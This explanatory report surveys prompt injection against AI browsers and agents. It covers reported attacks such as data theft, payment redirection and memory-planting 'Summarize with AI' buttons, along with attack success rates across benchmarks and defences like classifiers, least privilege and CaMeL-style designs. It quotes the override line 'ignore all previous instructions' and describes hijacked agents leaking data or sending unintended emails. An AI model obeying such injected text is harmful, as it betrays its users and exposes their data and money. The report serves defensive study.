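In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven AI browsers in January and February. They got ChatGPT Atlas's agent to take content from one site and submit it to another. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet gave their agents enough access for a similar attack, but for these three the study shows only what could happen if an injection succeeded. Brave, Edge and Firefox restricted their agents more.

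Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in such browsers, the separation between sites is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include a complete injection attack. That is a fair objection to using the study as evidence of how likely an attack is, but it doesn't address the concern about access. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the work.

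At the end of June, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reported that the security company LayerX had extracted sensitive data from all six AI browser tools it tested, and that most of the vendors had not yet fixed the problem. In August, Zenity Labs presented attacks on five browsers, including Edge. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that these attacks could steal information and take over accounts. The hostile text could arrive in an email, a calendar invitation or a social media post, according to Notebookcheck.

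The early 2026 ranking may not be permanent, since Edge is on Zenity's list. The two teams tested different attacks about half a year apart, and the products may have changed in between.

Some ways of hijacking an agent don't involve prompt injection. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described a flaw through which another browser extension could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The other extension triggered one of Claude's built-in tasks by imitating a click from the user. The fault was in the software around the model, so even a model that never followed instructions in what it read would have been vulnerable.

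### What attackers have actually tried

Most of the findings so far are demonstrations by people who wanted the flaw fixed, and several come from companies that sell security products. They show what is possible in a particular product at a particular time. Evidence that outsiders use these attacks has to come from elsewhere, and some of the best is from two searches published in early 2026.

Google searched several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive, for prompt injections. Each snapshot contains 2 to 3 billion pages. Google used software to find common injection phrases, then used its Gemini model to assess whether each phrase was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection.

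Many of the real injections were pranks, such as hidden text meant to change an assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted AI tools to promote their business. Others wanted to keep AI tools away, including one who sent them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and some contained commands to delete the user's files, but Google thought the deletion example it examined was unlikely to work. Google didn't find significant numbers of attacks using the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

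Some instructions to an AI are benign. For example, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens its report on injections by instructing AI agents not to follow the report's examples.

Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no counts, so the increase could represent a handful of pages or thousands. The scan also excluded most social media and could recognise only familiar wording. It would have missed an attack like EchoLeak, because that arrives in a private mailbox. The absence of advanced attacks on public web pages is therefore weak evidence about the risk to a company's email assistant.

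Microsoft (2026) examined email, but only for links to AI assistants. Over 60 days, it found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant a promotional instruction in an assistant's memory. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The senders were real businesses in fields including health, finance and law, and one was a security vendor. Any website owner can make such buttons with free tools.

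This attack can do harm without theft or payment. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example of a finance chief who clicks such a button and weeks later asks the assistant to compare suppliers. The assistant recommends the company that planted the instruction, and the answer looks like any other research. Microsoft doesn't document a real case of this. It counted attempts and reports that their effect varied between assistants and over time.

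Criminals have also begun to target agents. By early July 2026, the security company Zscaler had found malicious websites that impersonated legitimate services and contained hidden instructions (*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). SC Media reports that Zscaler linked one campaign to ten code repositories. The associated sites were designed to make agents send small payments, for example to settle a supposed copyright dispute. A second campaign failed to make AI models treat a fake version of the cryptocurrency service DeBank as genuine.

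## How often do prompt-injection attacks succeed?

Published success rates for indirect prompt injection range from zero to over 90%, and much of that range comes from how the tests are set up. A product's safeguards alone can make a large difference. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a document describing how it tested the model, Anthropic reports that 31.5% of attacks on its browser agent succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Leading models became more resistant during 2026, although some releases did worse than the models they replaced.

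The browser attacks came from professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They worked on 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the models' training, with ten attempts in each. Software checked whether each attack had achieved its goal. Anthropic counted only injections that reached the agent, because an agent that never opens the hostile page hasn't shown that it can resist the attack.

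Success rates are higher when counted by scenario. At least one of the ten attempts succeeded in 62.8% of scenarios without safeguards and in 3.9% with them. These figures are for the model with its reasoning mode on. With reasoning off, 17.8% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none with them.

The success rate may be higher than 0.5% for an attacker who targets this model, because the red-teamers developed their attacks against the previous model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on the others.

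### What the rate depends on

The same model can be much easier to hijack in one kind of work than in another. The table shows Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8 with reasoning on.

| Agent's work | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without → with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, without → with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 57.5% → 37.5% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 7.14% → 5.11% | 50.0% → 57.1% |
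| Browsing the web | 10 | 31.5% → 0.5% | 62.8% → 3.9% |

The safeguards stopped nearly all the browser attacks but made no significant difference to a persistent attacker on the computer-use test, where the rise from 50.0% to 57.1% is one scenario out of 14. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, because the attackers also differed. People devised the browser attacks, while an automated attacker called Shade, made by the security company Gray Swan, carried out the others. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) describes a method from a 14-model study meant to isolate one variable at a time.

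The harness can also change how much safer one model looks than another. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) introduces StakeBench, a test of web agents that pairs two models with two harnesses. In NanoBrowser, which divides planning and navigation between separate modules, indirect attacks succeeded 41.7% of the time against GPT-5 and 68.6% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. In BrowserUse, which runs a single agent in a loop, the rates were 53.0% and 53.9%. A company choosing between these models on security would therefore have a strong reason to prefer GPT-5 only if it used NanoBrowser. Both models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

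Success also depends on what the attacker wants. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that attacks on GPT-5.2 in the OpenClaw harness succeeded 65.0% of the time overall, and 88.2% of the time when the goal was to redirect a confidential email to the wrong person. Attempts to make agents send harmful messages or profile people in a discriminatory way tended to succeed less often because they were more likely to trigger a refusal. A changed email address probably looks more like ordinary work. So does a changed bank account, which suggests that the furniture retailer is also at higher risk.

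Small changes in wording matter too. In *InjecAgent* (2024), adding a standard line telling the model to ignore all previous instructions raised the success rate against GPT-4 from 23.6% to 47.0%. A fixed list of attacks also becomes less effective as developers train against it. Shade at first found no successful coding attacks on Anthropic's latest models. Anthropic and Gray Swan then trained a stronger version against older Claude models. It succeeded in 23 of the 40 coding scenarios on Opus 4.8, so the earlier failure was partly due to a weak attacker.

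The measured success rate also depends on how attacks are graded. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of 19 models, a judge model counted 19.6% of attack runs as successful, while a simpler set of rules counted 15.4%. In 90.7% of the StakeBench runs that human graders checked, they agreed with the judge model about whether the attack had succeeded. Errors of that size matter little when half the attacks succeed, but they could far exceed a true success rate of 1%.

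A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent isn't very capable. In the DTap tests, OSS-120B had a rate of 30.9%, about half that of GPT-5.2, because its limited context made it miss some of the injected text. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite resisted some attacks better than the larger Flash model, probably because it was less capable.

A model can resist an attack and still fail to complete the user's task. In INFUSE, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 8.4% of the time, but the model's score for completing the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. That drop might be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt a business.

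### What happens when attackers try again

The formula used for the legal answers also gives the chance that at least one of several independent attacks succeeds. At the browser agent's 0.5%, ten attempts have a 4.9% chance of at least one success and 100 attempts have a 39.4% chance. For 1,000 attempts, it is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

This is a useful warning against treating 0.5% as negligible, but attempts in the published tests were far from independent. The table below compares the formula's predictions with the actual results. All the results except those for Opus 4.5 are without safeguards. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 5 figures from Anthropic's *System Card* for that model (July 2026).

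| Model and test | Attempts | Success per attempt | At least one success, predicted | At least one success, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, browser | 10 | 31.5% | 98% | 62.8% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 | 7.03% | over 99.9% | 57.5% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 66% | 7.1% |

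The formula overestimates the attacker's chances every time because some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others. This is clearest in the last row, where a rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts means about 15 successes, all in one of the 14 scenarios. With 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time in that one and never in the other 13.

For a company, the average rate matters less than whether its own setup resembles the vulnerable scenario. If it does, a persistent attacker is likely to succeed quickly. At a 7.5% success rate per attempt, the chance that at least one of 31 independent attempts succeeds would be more than 90%.

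Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Its automated attacker, however, could practise on the test scenarios and then make 200 attempts at each without risking detection.

But the tests don't measure the advantage attackers get from sending one message to thousands of organisations that use the same assistant, or from putting it on a public web page for any agent to read. A message that works on one copy of a product has a good chance of working on the others. If campaigns of a thousand emails have an average success rate of 0.5%, most could therefore have no victims and a few could have hundreds.

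The risk per document depends on how many documents contain an injection, as well as on the attack success rate. Suppose the furniture retailer processes 100,000 documents a year and ten of them contain an injection. If each injection has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one successful attack that year is about 5%. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many business documents contain injections.

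### Competitions and outside tests

Competitions avoid stale attacks by paying people to find new ones. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week contest with 12 scenarios covering tool use, coding and browsing. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking and could submit only one successful attack per scenario on each model. Opus 4.8 resisted attacks better than Sonnet 4.6 and the comparable models from other developers, but worse than Opus 4.7. Anthropic tested its own models without their product safeguards, while the other models may have had safeguards.

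Gray Swan also turns attacks from competitions into benchmarks. It developed the latest benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in which an attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing private data or making an unintended payment. The organisers selected 1,130 attacks from the competition entries that worked on several models.

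Anthropic's Opus 5 card gives the chance that a prompt-injection attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. It was 2.0% against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, and 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, it was 20.0% against Sol, the most capable, 30.4% against Terra, and 43.9% against Luna.

Anthropic has an interest in a comparison that its own model wins, but Claude also did better than other models of that period in the DTap tests. Indirect attacks succeeded 9.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 58.1% against GPT-5.4 and 56.3% against Gemini 3 Pro, with each model running in its own developer's harness. When Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both ran in OpenClaw, the rates were 12.5% and 59.1%.

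Claude's lead does not extend to the newest models in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, took realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, from a benchmark called GDPval and added attacks based on ones its researchers had found in real systems. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. The table gives results for some of the 22 models tested.

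| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The margins of error are too wide to separate GPT-6 Astra from the two Claude models. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Claude is larger than those margins, but it may hold only for this set of attacks. PromptArmor's business benefits from alarming numbers, and it promotes FrontierBreach as having the highest success rates on leading models. The benchmark is therefore a better guide to how models compare on these attacks than to how often attacks succeed in general. It doesn't cover Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

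Developers' own reports are hard to compare because some are more detailed than others. VentureBeat reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published by June 2026 and found that only Anthropic had broken down its attack success rates by the kind of tool the agent was using.

### Why figures from different tests can't be ranked

Success rates vary widely between tests, so comparing models across different tests can be misleading. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time for a single attempt on the competition benchmark, 0.56% in coding, 3.7% in the browser without safeguards, and 10.0% in FrontierBreach. FrontierBreach also tested Gemini 4 Carbon, and attacks on it succeeded 2.4% of the time, about a quarter of the rate for Opus 5. Comparing that 2.4% with Opus 5's 0.2% on the competition benchmark would make Opus 5 look 12 times as safe as Gemini.

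Comparisons over time can mislead in the same way. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards. Opus 4.8's rate of 31.5% comes from a newer test with harder environments and stronger attacks, which Anthropic adopted after Opus 4.8 scored close to zero on the previous one. The two rates therefore don't show that Opus 4.8 is four times as vulnerable.

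Even a single test can favour some models over others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Shade test in which Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded real agent sessions on the new model, starting each from the point where the injection appeared. The report warns against comparing models on this test because Shade was trained against Claude models, and because a model may behave oddly when it takes over a session that another model began. This training probably made Shade better at attacking Claude than Beam, so Beam could look safer than it is. In FrontierBreach, attacks on Beam succeeded 72.9% of the time.

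### Are newer models more resistant?

Comparisons within one test avoid most of these problems. The table gives attack success rates per attempt or per run, and the rates for the Claude models are those without added safeguards.

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding | Opus 4.8: 7.03% | Opus 5: 0.56% |
| Anthropic, browser | Opus 4.8: 31.5% | Opus 5: 3.7% |
| Anthropic, computer use | Opus 4.7: 0.46% | Opus 4.8: 7.14% |
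| Anthropic, browser | Mythos Preview: 5.9% | Mythos 5: 29.7% |
| DTap | GPT-5.2: 66.2% | GPT-5.4: 58.1% |
| FrontierBreach | GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 7.6% |
| FrontierBreach | Grok 4.5: 91.4% | Grok 4.7: 33.3% |
| FrontierBreach | Kimi K3: 31.4% | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 50.0% |
| INFUSE | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 17.6% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview: 41.9% |

The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI have become much more resistant to prompt injection, and the improvement at OpenAI seems recent. On the competition benchmark, attacks succeeded about as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against GPT-5.5 (20.0% and 20.8% within 15 attempts), but in FrontierBreach they succeeded less than a quarter as often against GPT-6 Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol.

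Newer models aren't always more resistant to prompt injection. Opus 4.8 was about 15 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.7 on the computer-use test. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.8 was also somewhat less robust in coding, but considers the tradeoff worthwhile because the newer model less often mistakes harmless text for an attack.

A model can also improve in one setting and get worse in another. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it announced that the model had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. But browser attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about five times as often as those on Mythos Preview. This comparison draws on two system cards, but both report the same figures for Opus 4.8, so the test appears to be the same. A company that upgrades its model therefore can't assume that its agent has become safer, and should repeat its own injection tests with the tools the agent uses.

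In a recent test with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. This doesn't show that prompt injection is solved for browser agents, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested it might be. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would be consistent with a true vulnerability rate of up to 2.3% of scenarios. They weren't a random sample, and the red-teamers had developed the attacks against an older model. The result is also mostly due to the safeguards, since attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios without them, while attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in only one with them.

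## Which defences limit prompt injection?

Training the model, marking untrusted text and screening for attacks make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but they don't guarantee that it will fail. Other defences limit what an agent can do if it obeys hostile text. These limits can rule out a particular harm, such as a payment to an unknown account, but they also prevent some of the work the agent was meant to do.

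### Making the model less likely to obey

Developers train models to resist injections. Anthropic puts injections into simulated web pages during training and rewards the model for recognising and refusing them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training a model to attack its browser agent. The attacking model tries an injection on a simulated copy of the agent, receives a record of what the agent did, and revises the attack. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked. In one successful attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a hostile email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

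A company that can't retrain a model can mark untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two common methods. "Spotlighting" marks or encodes untrusted text to make its origin clearer to the model, while "sandwich prompting" repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both are easy to add to an existing system, but they depend on the model responding as intended.

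A classifier can also screen text before it reaches the agent. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) trains one for AI browsers on web pages with and without injections. Many of the harmless pages contain text that resembles an attack, so suspicious words alone don't identify an injection. The system scans the raw output of any tool that can return outside content and splits long pages into chunks. If the classifier flags any chunk, the software replaces the whole page with a notice, and the agent can try something else.

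BrowseSafe caught 84.1% of the hostile pages in its test and wrongly flagged about 1.7% of the harmless ones. Because most pages are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can block many of them. If one page in 1,000 contained an injection, then in 100,000 pages the classifier would catch about 84 of the 100 hostile ones and block about 1,700 harmless ones, so roughly 95% of its alarms would be false.

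Data from a real browser agent show the same problem. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger test by some of the same researchers, collected about 1.09 million different pages that a classifier or keyword rules had flagged as suspicious. A panel of three models judged that only 5.3% of them contained an injection.

Screening also works less well on unfamiliar attacks. BrowseSafe's F1 score, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, was about 90% in the standard test. It fell to 79% when the injections were in parts of the page where the training data had none.

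The newer detectors in *BrowseSafe++* are small and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages. They wrongly flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of harmless pages, depending on the input format. GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model at this task, wrongly flagged 14% to 15%. Both studies involved staff of Perplexity, which makes the AI browser Comet and so has an interest in showing that its detectors work.

A model that can detect an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same hostile pages twice, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that page as an attack in the classification test. This is a good reason to screen pages in a separate step before the agent reads them.

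#### Tests with attackers who adapt

Testing with a fixed set of attacks makes these defences look stronger than they are. When Chen and colleagues replayed injections from their collection unchanged, the attacks succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. An automated attacker that could revise the injections over up to 64 attempts succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against five other models. Most of these models are no longer the newest.

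In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, including spotlighting, according to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026).

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that input filters usually miss fully developed attacks. These attacks resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people, so detecting one is like detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore also recommends limiting the damage a deceived agent can do, just as a company caps the refunds a customer-service worker can give.

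### Limiting what the agent can do

*Least privilege* means giving a program only the access its task requires. David C recommends that a model have no more privileges than the person whose information it is processing at the time, a simple rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who emails the furniture retailer can't make payments from its bank account, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

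Meta has a similar rule, which Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

Meta's rule is broader than Willison's three conditions for data theft because it also covers actions that change things, such as making payments and deleting files. An assistant that reads supplier emails, looks up bank details and pays invoices has all of the rule's three properties. Meta presents the rule as a way to avoid the most severe consequences, not every harm.

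Dongol proves that a harness can stop an injection from leaking extra data by withdrawing every tool the injection could use. The harness must withdraw them no later than the agent's first read of untrusted text and never restore them. If it withdraws them later, the model can act on the hostile text in the meantime.

A computer has checked this proof, but it applies only to agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, and it makes some assumptions about how the model follows instructions. It also covers only leaks, not unauthorised payments that reveal nothing. The defence can make an agent less useful, because an agent that has lost its email tool can't answer the message it has just read. Dongol points out that a monitor that blocked every action would also count as secure, so developers need to test separately whether the agent can still do its job.

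**Restricting outbound connections** makes data theft harder. OpenAI uses a system called Safe Url to detect when ChatGPT is about to send something it learned in a conversation to a third party, and then either show the user the information and ask for permission or block the transfer. A company can also limit which outside services an agent may contact, but this doesn't help if an attacker can get the data out through a permitted service. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an injection that could make an agent with permission to send email include confidential data in a plausible message.

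**Confirmation requests** ask a person to approve a consequential action before the agent takes it. ChatGPT Atlas, for example, asks before it completes a purchase or sends an email. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful person can miss data hidden in an outgoing message.

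The wording of the request also matters. Dongol compares approving the use of a tool with approving one exact action. If a manager only approves "a payment", an injected payment could use up that approval before the intended one goes through. Approving an exact amount and account number prevents this. But if the criminal has changed the account number on the lamp invoice, the request will match the invoice when the manager compares them, so the request should show the account number from the retailer's own supplier record.

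### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Very little through documents, because the model doesn't read them |
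| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text | Falsify what the reading model returns |
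| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Falsify the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the first action, such as a database search |

Map-reduce can protect, for example, an agent that searches a company's files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. If a single model read all the files, instructions in one hostile file could make it send other documents to the attacker. With a separate model for each file, a hostile file can at worst be mistaken for an invoice.

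#### CaMeL step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known example of the code-then-execute design. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Suppose an employee of the furniture retailer asks it to pay the lamp maker's latest invoice:

1. A planning model receives the employee's request and a description of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the total and the account number, and schedules a payment.
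2. Ordinary code runs the program and fetches the invoice. The planning model never reads it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the total and the account number.
4. The code stores each value with a label recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the payment goes out, the code checks the labels against the retailer's policy and allows or refuses the payment.

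The criminal's hidden sentence reaches only the second model. It can make that model return the wrong account number, but it can't add a step to the program. Without the check in step 5, the original plan would still send the money to the criminal.

Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a suitable policy, which blocks a transfer if either the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. This would stop the fraud, but it would also stop an honest invoice from being paid, because the amount comes from an email. The retailer could take the account number from its supplier record and the amount from its own purchase order, but it would then overpay by 3,000 kroner, because the credit for damaged lamps appears only on the invoice.

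#### What CaMeL costs, and its 2026 successors

Agents using CaMeL complete fewer tasks, but Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss as comparatively modest on AgentDojo, a test in which agents use tools such as email and calendars. The loss is much larger when an agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to this kind of work and kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

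The planning model can't see the screen, so its program has to handle anything that might appear there, such as a cookie banner or a login page. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. An attacker still can't add actions to the plan, but can mislead the model that reads the screen. The program may then take the wrong one of its existing branches and, for example, open a malicious website.

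Peters-Gill and colleagues found a different gap when several agents work together. They protected each of three agents with CaMeL and put a hostile instruction in a database of job applicants. The first two agents treated the text from the database as untrusted, but the coordinating agent included the text in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

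The paper's solution, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On the paper's benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected individually and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two rates are so close that the worked example is better evidence of the gap than the averages. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

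CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any of it runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a particular action, and send a faulty plan back for repair. Because it checks a simplified version of the program, it may reject some safe plans.

Using only part of CaMeL may not help. *INFUSE* tested a simplified version on agents that run commands on a computer. This version kept a policy based only on the user's request but left out CaMeL's separate reading model. It did not clearly reduce successful attacks, whereas a model trained against injections did. The result for the simplified version does not apply to CaMeL itself.

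### Protecting an assistant that pays suppliers

Suppose the furniture retailer wants an assistant that reads supplier emails and pays invoices. It could start by choosing a model that does well in the retailer's own injection tests, marking the text of each email as untrusted and screening attachments. These steps would stop many attacks that rely on hidden instructions, but they wouldn't stop a criminal who replaces the account number on an invoice, because that invoice contains no instruction to detect or resist.

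Removing abilities protects against both kinds of fraud. The table shows some that the retailer could restrict.

| Ability | Restriction | Work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Only a person can do it, after phoning the supplier on a known number | Automatic updates when a supplier really does change banks |
| Paying any account | The payment software uses only accounts already on file | Automatic payment of new suppliers |
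| Choosing the amount | The amount comes from an open order, and the software pays each order once | Automatic handling of credits, part-deliveries and invoices without an order |
| Sending email | The assistant only drafts replies, and a person sends them | Instant answers to suppliers |
| Searching all company files | The assistant sees only the documents of the supplier whose email it is reading | Comparisons between suppliers |
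| Opening web addresses | The harness blocks them | Collecting invoices that suppliers provide as download links |

The restrictions on payments matter most, and the payment software has to enforce them, since an injection could override an instruction to the model. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid login gives an agent access to a system but doesn't establish which actions it is authorised to take.

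With these limits, the assistant can still match routine invoices to orders and pay them. The lamp invoice would go to a person because of the credit. The time the retailer saves therefore depends on how many invoices match an order exactly. If most need a person's review, the retailer may be tempted to loosen the rules, but it could first let the assistant prepare those payments for approval.

Logging helps with attacks that get past the model. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so a series of refused payments or failed tool calls may be an early warning.

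### Can prompt injection be solved?

In his December 2025 post for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be. He suggests that a task may not suit a language model if the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk. He also warns of a wave of breaches like the one that came after websites began using databases, when few sites had protected themselves against SQL injection.

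Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. Attack success rates against the best models have fallen since then, but David C's argument is about how models process text, so a lower rate doesn't refute it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, by contrast, claim "provable resistance" for their restricted designs. The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. The guarantees for the restricted designs come from the ordinary code around the model, and David C recommends both their paper and CaMeL to developers. It is still unclear how much useful work a restricted agent can do. The evidence so far is encouraging for tasks with predictable steps, such as paying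 matched invoices, and much weaker for operating a computer through its screen.

The guarantees also hold only if the code that runs the plan has no serious bugs, the company has written the right policy, and the user's request is trustworthy. The request may not be trustworthy if the user has pasted in text from a website. Dongol's proofs exclude several known problems, such as malicious tools and planning models that write the wrong plan.

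Even if all the assumptions hold, the guarantees cover the agent's actions but not the accuracy of its reports. In one example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss. An injection in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the schedule.

The same could happen to the retailer if a dishonest supplier hid a sentence in an email that made the reading model leave a credit out of its summary. CaMeL would run every step as planned and make no forbidden payment, but the employee would receive a false summary that looked like any other. The summary would still be labelled as coming from the supplier's email, so the software could at least display its source.

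## What have unchecked errors cost the organisations that relied on them?

Most of the penalties on record are modest. Among US court decisions on lawyers' AI errors that include a sum of money, the median is $3,000. The consulting firm Deloitte refunded about a fifth of its fee for an Australian government report with invented references. Clients, opponents and customers also lose time and money, but usually nobody totals these losses. The records cover only errors that somebody caught and made public.

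### The database of court filings

The fullest record is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started in 2025. It lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually false citations. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out allegations that no court took up, and it doesn't try to track every fake citation. In some entries, the only outcome listed is a warning.

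The database had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company that downloaded the entries two days later. Of the US cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The table shows Vaquill AI's yearly counts of the lawyer cases, with monthly averages calculated from them. It leaves out one lawyer case that has no date.

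| Year | US cases involving a lawyer | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 0.3 |
| 2024 | 14 | 1.2 |
| 2025 | 207 | 17 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 | 39 |

The database's growth has stopped accelerating. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025) reported 87 cases in mid-May 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 by late December. The average between those dates was 2.8 new cases a day. It rose to 5.3 from then until 17 May 2026, and was 5.0 from May to October. Courts may be seeing a steadier flow of errors, or Charlotin may be recording about as many as he can. He told Bloomberg Government in December that the work was "starting to feel a bit too much".

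Most lawyers in the database paid little or nothing. Only 158 of the 587 US entries include a dollar figure above $1, and 116 include a professional sanction, so more than half have neither. Some of these fields are incomplete, and the dollar figures mix fines with orders to pay the other side's legal fees.

### From invented cases to invented quotations

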